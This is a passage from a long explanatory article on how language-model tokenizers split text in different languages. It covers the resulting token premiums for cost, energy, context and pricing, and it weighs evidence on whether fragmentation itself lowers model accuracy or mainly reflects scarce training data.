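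Yoruba had the highest premium on GPT-4o's tokenizer, 2.37, although it uses the Latin alphabet. Its spelling includes tone marks and dots under letters, which may be rare in the text used to train tokenizers. The Yoruba figure is less certain than the Bengali one, because the Yoruba text was machine-translated and speakers properly reviewed only the Bengali and Hindi versions. The Bengali figure may understate the premium for ordinary prose, since the translations kept Python's error names in English. Among the shortest items, the Bengali premium rose from 1.65 to 2.11 when Roy and colleagues counted only those written mostly in Bengali script.

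Schools with poor internet access might prefer an open model that runs on their own computers. This removes the per-token fee, but with Qwen2.5 or Mistral 7B, the extra tokens in each Bengali lesson would still take more memory and time. Newer open models with larger vocabularies, such as Gemma 3, may have less of this problem.

The effect on memory is clearest in small models. *Efficiency Measured in English* (2026) examines TinyLlama, whose context window of 2,048 tokens holds about 1,528 words in Latin script but only 91 in Kannada, a language of southern India. Kannada words tend to carry more meaning than English ones, so the loss of content is smaller than the 17-fold gap in words suggests. A model also stores intermediate results for every token it processes. For a batch of 32 sentences of 30 words each, TinyLlama would need about 52 megabytes to store these results for Latin-script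 text and 490 for Kannada.

Losing context can make answers worse even if the splitting itself does no harm. In 2023 ChatGPT had a window of 4,096 tokens, and Ahia and colleagues often put worked examples in the prompt. Most Telugu and Amharic test items left no room for even one. In languages where examples did fit, they usually improved ChatGPT's results. They did not help BLOOMZ, an open multilingual model, so extra room does not benefit every model.

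Context windows have since grown large enough to hold a few examples in almost any language, so the limit now matters more for long documents and conversations. A co-founder of the Indian investment fund Activate AI, quoted by IT之家, gives the example of a tutor that has to remember a pupil's past mistakes and the explanations already tried. That history fills the window sooner in a language with a high token premium.

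### Waiting time and long inputs

Models read a prompt largely in parallel but write the answer one token at a time. Krupp, Calatrava-Nicolas and colleagues timed a small Mistral model through the company's commercial service in *The Real Cost of Context* (2026). Writing a token took about 6.7 milliseconds and reading one took about 0.02, not counting effects that grow with length. At that rate, the chatbot's 400-token English answer would take 2.7 seconds to write, and the 1,600-token equivalent would take 10.7.

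Someone reading the answer as it appears might hardly notice the delay, because even with a premium of 4, this model would write the equivalent of about 30 English words per second, much faster than people read. The delay matters more when a model reasons at length before answering, or when a program has to wait for the complete text.

For long inputs, time and energy can rise faster than the number of tokens. Most language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to compare each token with those before it. Four times as many tokens means about sixteen times as many pairs to compare. Most of the other work is the same for every token, so it grows only fourfold.

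Krupp and colleagues measured how these parts add up, running the model on their own hardware with 10,000 to 200,000 tokens of input. With I tokens read and O tokens written, the energy used fits the formula

energy = a + bI + cI² + dO + eIO

The last term arises because the model attends to the input for each token it generates. The table applies their figures for two Nvidia H200 chips to a long document and a short answer, in English and in a language with a premium of 4. Energy is in watt-hours.

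| Part of the cost | 20,000 read, 500 written | 80,000 read, 2,000 written | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed overhead (a) | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1 |
| Reading, proportional part (bI) | 0.07 | 0.28 | 4 |
| Reading, squared part (cI²) | 0.04 | 0.64 | 16 |
| Writing, proportional part (dO) | 0.28 | 1.13 | 4 |
| Looking back while writing (eIO) | 0.09 | 1.37 | 16 |
| Total | 0.56 | 3.50 | 6.3 |

So four times as many tokens take 6.3 times the energy. The corresponding formula for Mistral's service gives response times of 4.0 and 18.7 seconds, a ratio of 4.6. In a conversation as short as the chatbot's, the parts that grow sixteenfold would be tiny, and the total would rise no more than fourfold. A customer who pays a flat price per token still pays four times as much for the long document, and the provider covers any increase in cost beyond that.

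Doubling the number of tokens should roughly double the cost of training a model. Developers normally train on sequences of a fixed maximum length, so twice as many tokens means roughly twice as many sequences rather than longer ones. Lundin and colleagues present a thought exercise in which the cost quadruples, which seems too high.

Some newer designs, such as Mamba2, avoid the problem for long inputs too. Mamba2 keeps a fixed-size summary instead of storing results for every earlier token. Its energy per token stays flat however long the document is, according to Fraunhofer IIS's *Rethinking the Energy Bill of Large Language Model Inference*. A premium of 4 would still mean about four times the energy.

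### How much of the energy gap comes from splitting

In November 2026, *Generative AI Consumes More Energy For Non-English Texts* (Krishna, 2026) reported much larger energy gaps. In a University of Michigan study, models used about eight times as much energy for Hindi as for English, more than 15 times as much for Bengali, and up to 180 times as much for some languages. The reported explanation is that models generate more tokens in these languages.

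That explanation combines how many tokens the tokenizer needs for a given answer with how much the model writes. The tokenizer alone can't account for the whole gap. Across the nine tokenizers that Arimbur and colleagues tested, the premium was at most 5.9 for Bengali and 4.8 for Hindi. Even the largest gap in CLEAR's survey of 200 languages was 17, far below 180. Attention could add something on long texts, but much of the remaining difference probably comes from models writing longer answers, repeating themselves or reasoning for longer. A fairer tokenizer would not necessarily change that.

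Token counts are also a poor guide to absolute energy use. In *Understanding Efficiency*, Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2026) found that the same model's energy use can vary by orders of magnitude depending on numerical precision and how requests are batched and scheduled. For this reason, *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026), a plan for a study comparing languages, rules out calculating energy from token counts. The Michigan researchers suggest that developers of multilingual models report energy use to make the sources of the gaps easier to identify.

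### Falling prices

Falling prices shrink the premium in dollars but not as a ratio. People often argue that AI is getting cheaper so fast that the premium will soon not matter. If prices fell tenfold in a year, the chatbot's two monthly bills of $72 and $288 would become $7.20 and $28.80. The difference would shrink from $216 to $21.60, but the larger bill would still be four times the smaller one.

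The premium can also be expressed as a delay. If prices fall tenfold a year, they fall fourfold in log 4 ÷ log 10 = 0.60 years, so speakers of a language with a premium of 4 would get today's English price about seven months late. For a premium of 17, the delay would be almost 15 months. This assumes that cheaper models improve as quickly in the other language as in English, which may be optimistic.

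The extra cost is already small for light users. Roy and colleagues estimate that Yoruba costs an extra 18 cents per 1,000 requests on GPT-4o, counting only the text the model reads. Businesses may respond to cheaper tokens by using more of them instead of spending less, especially as AI agents read large amounts of text at every step. A company with a fixed budget would still get a quarter as much work done in a language with a premium of 4. Lower prices also do not enlarge the context window.

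Only a change in the tokenizer changes the ratio, and it can make the ratio worse. Switching from GPT-4's tokenizer to GPT-4o's lowered the premium for Nepali and Hindi, but Arimbur and colleagues found that it raised the premium for Santali, an Indian language with its own script, from 12.76 to 13.72.

### Charging for something other than tokens

Ahia and colleagues urged companies to price more fairly. One option is to charge by the character. Suppose that 95% of a provider's traffic is in English, the rest is in a language with a premium of 4, and both languages use the same number of characters for the same content. To keep the same revenue, the provider would have to raise English prices by 15%, while the other language's bill would fall by 71%. Speakers of any other language that needs as many characters as English and has a premium below 1.15 would also pay more.

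Charging by the character would benefit Finnish, since its texts are hardly longer than English ones in characters. It would benefit Chinese even more, because each character conveys so much. Chinese could become far cheaper than English without taking any less computation to process, so charging by the character would replace one inequality with another.

Charging by the byte instead of the token would make speakers of many Asian languages pay more relative to English speakers. On GPT-4o's tokenizer, Nepali has a token premium of 1.62, and its tokens average 7.8 bytes compared with 5.0 for English. Its byte premium is therefore about 1.62 × 7.8 ÷ 5.0 = 2.5.

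A provider could instead charge by content, dividing each token count by the language's premium, as measured on translated text. Equal content would then cost about the same in every language. Because the provider would bear the cost of fragmentation, it would have a reason to improve its tokenizer, but also to neglect languages on which it earned less. This pricing would be hard to apply to messages that mix languages, and a discount based on edited translations could be too small for dialects and informal spelling.

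A more modest step would be to disclose the cost differences without changing prices. The Activate AI co-founder wants every major lab to publish what equally difficult tasks cost in each language and to commit to measurable improvements for the languages it serves worst.

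## The view that splitting itself makes models worse

In heavily split languages, models usually give worse answers as well as costing more to use, and some researchers think the splitting is part of the reason. They propose several ways it could do harm and point to studies in which models score lower on languages with higher fertility.

### Less text for the same training budget

Developers usually plan training in tokens. If they set aside a billion tokens for a language with a token premium of 4, the model trains on only as much content as 250 million English tokens would hold. Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) found in *Defragmenting Language Models* that Qwen3's tokenizer needs about ten times as many tokens for Odia as for English, although the texts have similar numbers of characters. A billion tokens of Odia would then hold about a tenth as much content as a billion tokens of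 English.

The Nepali experiment by Regmi and colleagues is consistent with this account, since most of the better tokenizer's advantage came from fitting more text into the same number of tokens.

The mechanism applies only when the budget limits training. In many low-resource languages, the text runs out first. A developer with only a small collection of Odia text can train on all of it with either tokenizer, and the worse one requires more compute without reducing the amount of training text.

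### Pieces that carry little meaning

A model learns a set of numbers for each token from the contexts in which the token occurs. The token *meeting* mostly occurs where people write about meetings. The piece *tet* from the Swedish *mötet* also ends *universitet* ("university") and *kvalitet* ("quality"), so by itself it carries little information about what any of them means. A single byte of a Devanagari letter carries even less information about the words it appears in.

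The effect of splitting is hard to test because the words that get their own tokens are also more common. In *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) addressed this by comparing words just inside and just outside the vocabulary's size limit. BPE adds entries in order, so if a developer stops at 32,000, the last entry and the next candidate are about equally common, but only the last entry becomes a token. If the model predicts words just inside the limit much better than words just outside it, the tokenizer is the likely cause.

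In models with 850 million parameters, representing a word as one token instead of two made its characters about 2.7 times as probable, an increase of about 1 nat in log-probability. In models with fewer than 100 million parameters, the effect reached about 17 times, or 2.88 nats.

This is some of the best evidence that splitting has an effect of its own, since the words on either side of the limit hardly differ in frequency. It is less clear how much the effect matters in current models, which are far larger than 850 million parameters. The effect was weaker in the larger models tested, although it grew as training went on. Lesci and colleagues also prove that a perfectly trained model would show no effect, because splitting a word removes no information from the text, so any harm must come from imperfect learning.

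### Related words cut in unrelated places

Lundin and colleagues give the example of Swahili verbs, which can combine subject, tense and object in one word. *Ninakupenda* ("I love you") consists of *ni* (I), *na* (present), *ku* (you) and *penda* (love). *Alikupenda* ("she loved you") ends in the same *ku* and *penda*. A tokenizer trained on little Swahili might split the first as *nin-aku-penda* and the second as *alik-up-enda*. The two words would then share no token, and the model would have to learn separately for each word that it contains the verb "love".

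Cuts of this kind seem to be common in Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) scored tokenizers on how accurately their cuts matched the boundaries between meaningful parts of Bashkir words. The best score was 0.093 out of 1.

There is less evidence that splitting words in better places would help. In the Bashkir study, fertility relative to Turkish matched the quality ranking of three models and boundary accuracy did not, but three models are too few to settle much. The research review in *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) reports that a Turkish tokenizer designed around word structure was competitive with ordinary ones but not consistently better.

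### Putting words back together

A language model processes text through a series of layers, 32 of them in Meta's Llama 2 7B. If later layers work with whole words, earlier layers first have to combine the pieces of each split word. Researchers call this detokenization, a term that *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces to Nelson Elhage and colleagues in 2022.

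Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested whether the last piece of a word comes to stand for the whole word. They took the numbers that Llama 2 computed for the last piece, put them into a new prompt in place of a word, and asked the model to repeat that word. With numbers from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote the full word 64% of the time. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's numbers worked. The model may still have represented the meaning of some of those words in a form that this test doesn't detect.

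Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, worked out how models do this assembly. Attention first carries a weak signal from the earlier pieces to the last one, and a feed-forward layer (which processes each position separately) then combines that signal with the last piece. All twelve models they studied work this way, mostly in the first 6% to 30% of their layers.

Busigin and Pinter artificially split English words that are normally one token to see what happens when a model fails to reassemble them. When they cut *advanced* into *ad* and *vanced*, Llama 2 predicted much the same next words as for the whole word, such as "technology". When they cut it into *advance* and *d*, the model predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently treating the *d* as the start of *draft* or *diet*. The model's top prediction matched the one for the whole word 78% of the time among the fifth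 of splits it reassembled best, and 24% of the time among the worst fifth.

Words split into more pieces take more layers to assemble. Llama 2 had largely assembled two-piece words by layer 2 and six-piece words by layer 6, which leaves most of the network for other processing even when a word is heavily split. The method needs a whole-word token for comparison. Rare words and names never have one, so it can't show whether they go through the same process.

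Models seem to process other languages similarly. Mehta and colleagues found models merging pieces step by step in languages from English to Gujarati. In one example, the tokenizer split the name *Layla* into *L*, *ay* and *la*. The model formed *Lay* in the first layer and the full name by the fifth.

Models also appear to rely on the words they rebuild. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models English questions split into single letters, then removed the traces of the rebuilt words from the models' internal states. Accuracy dropped sharply when the removal started in the early layers, but hardly at all when it started in the late ones. Even without this removal, splitting the text into letters lowered accuracy on a set of hard science questions by 33.8 percentage points for Llama 3.2 3B, but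 by only 4.0 for Gemma 2 9B.

Some models reassemble split words much better than others. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) found that further training improved word assembly in Arabic and German, but not in Chinese. A model might therefore reassemble a language's words badly because the tokenizer cuts them into many pieces, or because the model has had little training on that language.

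### What one extra split does

Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, measured the effect of splitting a single token. In 20 English sentences, they cut one token in two at each of 526 possible places and recorded how well the base model OLMo 2 7B predicted the text that followed. The median split lowered the log-probability of the correct continuation by 0.11 nats, making it about 10% less likely, but 39.2% of the splits improved the prediction. The worst split, *river* into *riv* and *er*, lowered the log-probability by 4.02 nats, making the continuation about 56 times less likely.

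Ordinary Wikipedia text gave similar results, with a median of 0.13 nats and 37% of splits helping. The worst tenth of the harmful splits accounted for a third of the total harm. Harm also accumulated when Wolf and colleagues made up to 20 splits in each of 16 sentences. Predictions got worse on average in all 16, and in nine of them the later splits did more damage than the earlier ones.

In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) ran a similar experiment in 27 languages. Random cuts lowered test scores by an average of 24% for Llama 3.1 8B, 11% for Qwen3 8B and 10% for Gemma 3 12B. Most of the loss remained when the new cuts produced almost the same number of tokens, so longer inputs were not the main cause. In that comparison, accuracy fell by 0.1 percentage points in English, 6.8 in Nepali and 7.8 in Hungarian.

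Ghosh and Jyothi conclude that languages that tokenizers split more heavily are more sensitive to such changes. But the regressions they report compare questions within each of four languages (English, Basque, Italian and Chinese), not one language with another.

Both experiments also split text in ways that were rare or absent in the model's training, whereas ordinary Bengali text is split the same way as in training. This seems to make a large difference. Qwen3's tokenizer normally splits Bengali almost into single characters, and the model answered 57.7% of a set of science questions correctly. Gemma 3, a larger model with a better Bengali vocabulary, got 65.6%. When Ghosh and Jyothi split the Bengali text into single characters for both models, Gemma 3 fell to 47.0% and Qwen3 only to 53.0%. Training on small pieces apparently makes a model better at handling them, so artificial splits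 probably overstate the harm from a language's normal ones.

### Fertility and accuracy across languages

Many people are persuaded by correlations that go back to *How Good is Your Tokenizer?*, a 2021 study by Phillip Rust and colleagues. They introduced fertility as a measure of tokenizer quality and found that it correlated with performance in multilingual encoder models, which analyse text but don't generate it. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* summarizes the study as finding that a tokenizer dedicated to one language could matter about as much as the amount of training data.

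Later studies found similar patterns. *LAMB* (2026), which introduces a language model for Latin, compared 12 tokenizers and found correlations of −0.78 to −0.94 between fertility and scores on four of five tasks. The authors warn that shared data may explain part of these correlations, because a tokenizer built from text like the model's training data tends to have low fertility. Their own model, which learned from different text than its tokenizer did, fits the pattern less well. It has the highest fertility of the Latin-specific models but also achieves top scores.

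In their study of 16 African languages, Lundin and colleagues tested 11 models on multiple-choice questions in five subjects and calculated fertility for the 10 models with public tokenizers. Higher fertility went with lower accuracy in all 50 combinations of model and subject. The relationship was statistically significant in 24 of them, and in 12 after correction for the number of tests. In those 12, accuracy was 8 to 18.5 percentage points lower for each additional token per word.

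All 50 results point in the same direction, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they come from the same languages and are not independent. Fertility also explained very little in some cases, such as DeepSeek R1 on global facts, where the slope was almost zero. The claim in the abstract of a March 2026 workshop version that fertility "reliably predicts accuracy" is too strong, since only about half of the results were significant. Lundin and colleagues caution that they cannot separate the tokenizer's effect from that of scarce training data.

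The average gap between English and the African languages was 30 percentage points, but it varied widely between models. These are five of the 11:

| Model | English accuracy (%) | Average in African languages (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 90.6 | 75.6 | 15.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 90.0 | 67.1 | 22.9 |
| GPT-4o | 88.6 | 62.2 | 26.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 88.4 | 54.0 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 79.2 | 39.0 | 40.2 |

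The two models with the smallest gaps, o1 and R1, are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. DeepSeek built R1 on the V3 base model and kept its tokenizer, so both models split text in African languages the same way. R1 still scored 13 points higher than V3 in those languages and less than 2 points higher in English, where there was little room to improve. Fragmentation therefore doesn't put a fixed limit on accuracy. Someone who blames the tokenizer could reply that reasoning compensates for the damage, but requires more tokens in languages that already need too many.

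Chiu (2026), in *TokLens*, looked for the same relationship in English across 22 models and found that no tokenizer measure predicted scores after controlling for model size. Chiu attributes this to tokenizers treating English too similarly for a difference to show. Among seven of the models, the share of English words kept whole ranged only from 64% to 73%.

Across those seven models and 11 languages, the share of words kept whole strongly predicted accuracy on a multilingual test. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with a score 5.7 points higher. Fertility was only a marginal predictor. The 5.7-point difference shrank to 4.3 when Chiu controlled for the number of Wikipedia articles in each language, a proxy for the amount of training text, and to 5.2 when controlling for the share of the vocabulary given to the language's script. Both effects remained significant.

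Chiu then compared five sizes of Qwen2.5, which share a tokenizer and a mix of training data. A tenfold increase in size raised the English score by 34.9 points and the Hindi score by 25.8. The tokenizer keeps 64% of English words whole but only 4% of Hindi words. Across the 11 languages, the correlation between the share of words kept whole and the gain from size was 0.91, or 0.78 after the same control for Wikipedia articles. Chiu calls Wikipedia a coarse proxy and all the findings correlational, because nobody outside the company that made the models knows how much Hindi was in the training data.

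*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) examined how a model's internal representation of itself as an assistant changes across 30 languages. The representation was weaker and less like the English one in languages that took more tokens per character. Controlling for each language's share of Common Crawl removed the link between tokens per character and strength. The link with similarity to English shrank but remained significant. Common Crawl is only a rough guide to a particular model's training data, so the remaining link could partly reflect that data.

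## The view that splitting is mainly a sign of scarce training data

Fertility and errors could correlate in much the same way even if splitting did no harm. A language that is rare in the training text, like Dutch in the toy corpus, gets few tokens in the vocabulary and also gives the model few examples to learn from. Those examples may also be worse, because text collections in lower-resource languages vary widely in quality, as *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* points out.

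### A correlation with no harm behind it

An invented example shows how strong the resulting correlation between splitting and accuracy can be. Nine languages fall into three groups by amount of training text. Each tenfold drop in text adds one token per word, because fewer words get their own vocabulary entry. The same drop lowers accuracy by 15 percentage points, because the model has less to learn from. Splitting itself has no effect on accuracy, and the small differences within each group are due to chance. Each cell gives one language's fertility (tokens per word) and accuracy.

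| Training text | Least split | Middle | Most split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion words | 1.2, 81% | 1.5, 78% | 1.8, 81% |
| 1 billion words | 2.2, 64% | 2.5, 67% | 2.8, 64% |
| 100 million words | 3.2, 51% | 3.5, 48% | 3.8, 51% |

Across all nine languages, the correlation between fertility and accuracy is −0.95, and accuracy falls by about 14 points for each additional token per word. Lundin and colleagues found a similar drop of 8 to 18.5 points for African languages. But among languages with the same amount of text, the trend is exactly zero. Someone who knew only the fertilities and the scores could not tell this case from one in which every extra token lowered accuracy.

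### Languages that build long words

In *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, Arnett and Bergen (2024) looked for the cause of such a gap by comparing agglutinative and fusional languages. Agglutinative languages, such as Turkish and Finnish, tend to add a separate piece to a word for each grammatical feature, while fusional languages, such as Spanish and Russian, often combine several features in one ending.

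Arnett and Bergen first confirmed that models do worse on agglutinative languages. Part of the evidence came from 1,989 small models, each trained on one of 252 languages. They matched languages by the number of training tokens and compared perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A language's type of word structure still helped to predict perplexity after they controlled for model size, amount of data and language family. They then tested three explanations for the gap.

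The first explanation was that tokenizers cut agglutinative words in the wrong places. Arnett and Bergen checked how often a tokenizer cut words in 22 languages exactly where the ending begins, as in *book* and *s*. It did this for 66.3% of the words it split in agglutinative languages and 53.3% in fusional ones, the opposite of what the explanation implies. This rate did not predict perplexity either.

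The second was that the tokenizers were less efficient for agglutinative languages. These languages took 3.5% more tokens on average for translations of the same text, but token counts did not predict perplexity. Rényi entropy, a measure of how evenly the vocabulary is used, did slightly better, accounting for 3% of the variation in perplexity, while the type of word structure accounted for 10%. Each language had its own tokenizer, so these results provide little evidence about the splitting that occurs when languages have to share one vocabulary.

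The third explanation was a hidden shortage of data, because a megabyte of text holds less content in a language with a high byte premium. Arnett and Bergen therefore used Goldfish, another family of single-language models, whose developers had scaled the training text to compensate. A language that needs three times as many bytes as English for the same content received three times as many bytes of text.

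Across 154 languages, the average perplexity of the Goldfish models was 143.62 for agglutinative languages and 132.63 for fusional ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). Arnett and Bergen concluded that word structure does not make a language harder for a model to learn, and that the gap comes from differences in the amount of data.

### Doubts about the vanishing gap

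*Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux, 2025) disputes that conclusion. A p-value of 0.077 means that if there were no gap, a difference at least this large would occur in about one experiment in 13. That is weak evidence that the gap has gone, and the average perplexity for agglutinative languages was still 8% higher. The averages are also unreliable because four languages, three of them agglutinative, had perplexities above 300.

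The two sets of models differed in more than the amount of data. The Goldfish tokenizers had 50,000 entries instead of 32,000, and the set of languages was different. Only three languages appeared in the tests of all three explanations. Poelman and colleagues argue that any of these changes could have narrowed the gap.

The first set of models had trained on equal numbers of tokens. Agglutinative languages needed only 3.5% more tokens for the same content, at least in the 63 languages that Arnett and Bergen measured, so the two groups had already trained on nearly equal amounts of content. Such a small shortage seems unlikely to have caused the original gap.

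Perplexity is also hard to compare across languages. Poelman and colleagues imagine a Spanish model with a perplexity of 20 on a question about playing chess. An English model might score 22 on the translation "Do you know how to play chess" and 18 on "Can you play chess", so which model looks better depends on the translation.

Some of these objections also weaken the evidence that the tokenizer is harmless. The test of where tokenizers cut words checks only one boundary per word and doesn't penalize extra cuts, so splitting *gathered* into eight single letters gets a perfect score. When Poelman and colleagues scored every boundary in 13 languages, neither group of languages did consistently better.

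They propose a cleaner experiment: train two models for each language with the same tokenizer and design, one on 10 megabytes of text and the other on 10 megabytes multiplied by the language's byte premium. If scarce data is to blame, the gap should be smaller among the second set of models.

Poelman and colleagues also suggest that the difficulty may come from the number of different tokens that can come next. In proceedings of the European Parliament, a token inside a word had on average 2.1 different neighbors in English and 7.1 in Finnish. This would make Finnish harder to predict even with plenty of data and sensible word splits, but they have not tested whether it explains the gap.

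### Changing the script but not the text

Another approach is to keep the training text the same and change how it is written. In *Happiness is Sharing a Vocabulary*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained 16 models from scratch, using four sets of eight languages and writing each set in four ways: the usual scripts, Latin letters, phonetic symbols and a cipher. The cipher shifted each letter of the Latin version by a fixed number of places, which differed between languages. With a shift of four, English *apple* becomes *ettpi*. The enciphered languages shared an alphabet but few meaningful pieces of words.

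The team fine-tuned each model on three tasks, using some languages that were absent from its original training. For these unfamiliar languages, Latin letters gave the best average in 11 of 12 comparisons. In one set, the average score for labeling parts of speech rose from 76.7% with the usual scripts to 88.4% with Latin letters. The amount of text was the same, so scarce data cannot explain the improvement.

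The number of tokens per word does not explain most of it either. The cipher reached 87.7% in the same comparison, apparently because with a shared alphabet the tokenizer did not have to replace unfamiliar characters with an "unknown" token. Tokenizers that start from bytes don't have this problem, so the gain would probably be smaller in current models.

Across all the results, fertility had a correlation of only −0.16 with scores on unfamiliar languages, and the correlation was not statistically significant within any of the three converted forms. The share of the vocabulary that a language's text used was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.42. Jung and colleagues conclude that models benefit when languages share longer tokens, which have more consistent meanings than short ones. Dataset size may also confound this second correlation, because a larger dataset uses more of the vocabulary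 and gives the model more examples.

### Why controlling for data can mislead

The amount of training data is hard to hold fixed when comparing real languages, so researchers rely on rough proxies such as the number of Wikipedia articles. Errors in a proxy can leave a correlation between splitting and worse model performance even if splitting does no harm.

Suppose it swaps just two of the nine invented languages between groups, the one with 1.8 tokens per word and the one with 2.2. A researcher who compares languages within the resulting groups will find that accuracy falls by about 15 points for each extra token, even though splitting still has no effect on accuracy.

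*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* used each language's share of Common Crawl as a substitute for its share of the training data. This substitute may be inaccurate for the model it studied, Qwen3, because the model's Chinese developer probably used a larger share of Chinese text than Common Crawl contains. Tokens per character and Common Crawl share had nearly equal weight in predicting how closely the assistant representation in each language resembled the English one (−0.43 and 0.49, respectively).

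Controlling for the amount of training data can also hide real harm from splitting. If each extra token in the invented example lowered a language's score by 3 points, splitting would account for 6 of the 30 points between the top and bottom groups. But within a group, it would account for only 1.8 points between the least and most split languages. Chance differences in the table are as large as 3 points, so nine languages would be too few to detect the effect.

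Splitting can also be a sign of scarce data and still cause errors. If a shortage of text leaves a language with few tokens of its own and this makes the model worse, more text could fix both problems. Crediting the whole improvement to data would then overlook the tokenizer's part in it. The Goldfish developers, for example, scaled the tokenizers' training text along with the models'. That probably mattered little, because *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* later found that such scaling did not change token counts.

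Heavy splitting can have causes other than scarce training data. Regmi and colleagues showed that a pre-tokenization rule can keep Nepali heavily split even when it makes up 95% of a tokenizer's training text. Comparing such languages with others is still difficult because scarce data and certain scripts often occur together. Even Meister and colleagues, who trained models that differed only in their tokenizers, could not fully separate the effect of a language's writing system from the effect of how much training data it had.

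### Where the two views disagree

Correlations across languages are unlikely to settle the dispute, but the two views predict different results when researchers vary the splitting while holding familiarity fixed, or the reverse.

| Comparison | If splitting itself does much of the harm | If scarce data does most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained on the same text with different tokenizers | A better tokenizer clearly improves results in heavily split languages | Results in those languages hardly change |
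| Equally common names, some kept whole and some split | The model treats the two groups differently | The difference disappears |
| Dialect and nonstandard spellings | Errors rise with the number of tokens, even among equally common spellings | Errors rise with rarity, even among spellings with equal token counts |
| The same harmful requests in different languages | The refusal gap is largest in heavily split languages, even with equal safety training | The refusal gap depends on how much general and safety training the model has had in each language |

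The first comparison requires training on the same text rather than the same number of tokens. With equal token counts, the better tokenizer would also give the model more text, so an improvement would be consistent with both views.

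## What happens when only the tokenizer is changed

Several teams have trained models that differ only in their tokenizer, so the results can be compared within each language. Most of them fixed the number of training tokens rather than the amount of text, and only some corrected for the resulting difference in the amount of text.

### One recipe, 54 tokenizers

Meister and colleagues trained 123 models for an October 2026 study. The main comparison uses one model for each of 54 tokenizers. Most of the other models are repeat runs, smaller versions or follow-up tests. The team built 52 of the tokenizers and took the other two from Llama 3 and Mistral NeMo, both open models. All 54 have about 128,000 entries. They differ in their pre-tokenization rules, how they encode characters, and the method and text used to build their vocabularies.

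Each model has 1.27 billion parameters and was trained on 9.2 billion tokens from the same 25 gigabytes of text. English makes up 37% of that text, 30 other languages make up a third, and the rest is mathematics and code. The amount of text in each of the 30 languages ranges from 14 megabytes for Catalan to 4.5 gigabytes for Russian. Meister and colleagues measured bits per byte on the same translated sentences in all 31 languages.

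To measure how much scores vary by chance between runs with the same tokenizer, the team retrained models for five of the tokenizers from different random starting points. A language's score typically varied by 0.0023 bits per byte across these repeat runs. In all 31 languages, scores varied more across the 54 tokenizers than across the repeat runs. The standard deviation across tokenizers was largest for Chinese, at 0.062 bits per byte.

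The team also compared 25 pairs of tokenizers that differ in a single choice. Here are four of them, with the change in average bits per byte over the 31 languages (lower is better). Changes smaller than about 0.003 could be due to chance.

| Change to the tokenizer | Change in bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary built from English only, not 31 languages | +0.039 |
| UnigramLM instead of BPE | +0.032 |
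| Tokens allowed to run across spaces | +0.013 |
| GPT-2's pre-tokenization rules instead of GPT-4o's | −0.002 |

Part of the UnigramLM result may come from the software, since the version used is known to perform worse than the original.

The last row may still be consistent with the finding by Regmi and colleagues that GPT-2's rule, which cuts words at their vowel signs, makes predictions worse in Nepali, because an average over 31 languages can hide harm to a few. Only four of the 31 (Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Thai) use scripts that the rule breaks up in this way. If bits per byte rose in each of the four by the 0.018 that Regmi and colleagues measured for Nepali, the average would rise by only 0.002.

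### Why 99.4% does not settle the dispute

Differences between languages account for 99.4% of the variation in bits per byte. That percentage depends on how far apart the languages are to begin with, so it is not strong evidence that tokenizers hardly matter.

Suppose one language scores 1.00 with a good tokenizer and 1.04 with a bad one, while another scores 0.50 and 0.54, where lower is better. The variance between the two languages is 0.0625 and the variance within them is 0.0004, so differences between languages account for 99.4% of the total. Yet the bad tokenizer makes the second language's score 8% worse.

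Much of the gap in bits per byte between real languages comes from how many bytes they use for the same content. The Chinese test sentences average 124 bytes and the Bengali translations 356, so a model that predicted both equally well would have almost three times as many bits per byte in Chinese. English also has several hundred times as much training text as Catalan, and such differences add to the gap independently of the tokenizer.

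Some harm from splitting could be part of the 99.4%. If all 54 tokenizers split Tamil more heavily than English, any damage common to all of them would count as a difference between the two languages. Only damage that varies between tokenizers would fall in the remaining 0.6%.

### Which languages depend most on the tokenizer

The choice of tokenizer matters more for languages with less training text. Meister and colleagues measured how widely each language's score varied across the 54 tokenizers, and found a rank correlation of −0.52 between that spread and the language's share of the training data. A correlation of −1 would mean that less text always went with a wider spread. The correlation was −0.69 without Chinese, Japanese and Thai, which do not put spaces between words.

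Chinese is the main exception. It has the sixth-largest share of the training text but the widest spread in bits per byte. When the spread is measured in bits per sentence, Chinese falls to third, behind Bengali and Tamil, and the overall correlation stays about the same (−0.54).

Some of the extra spread is probably chance, because scores for languages with little text also vary more between repeat runs with the same tokenizer. Script may contribute too, since many of these languages use non-Latin scripts. Considered separately, use of a non-Latin script accounts for 17% of the variation in spread and the amount of training text accounts for 8%, but both figures change considerably with the choice of languages and controls.

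No tokenizer was best for every language, and 16 of the 54 came first in at least one. On average, any two languages had about 71% of tokenizer pairs in the same order, compared with the 50% expected if their rankings were unrelated. The tokenizer with the best average score was still a good compromise, ranking no lower than 11th in any of the ten languages with the least training text, where the choice matters most. In languages with plenty of text, a lower rank usually made little difference to the score.

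### Leaving a language out of the vocabulary

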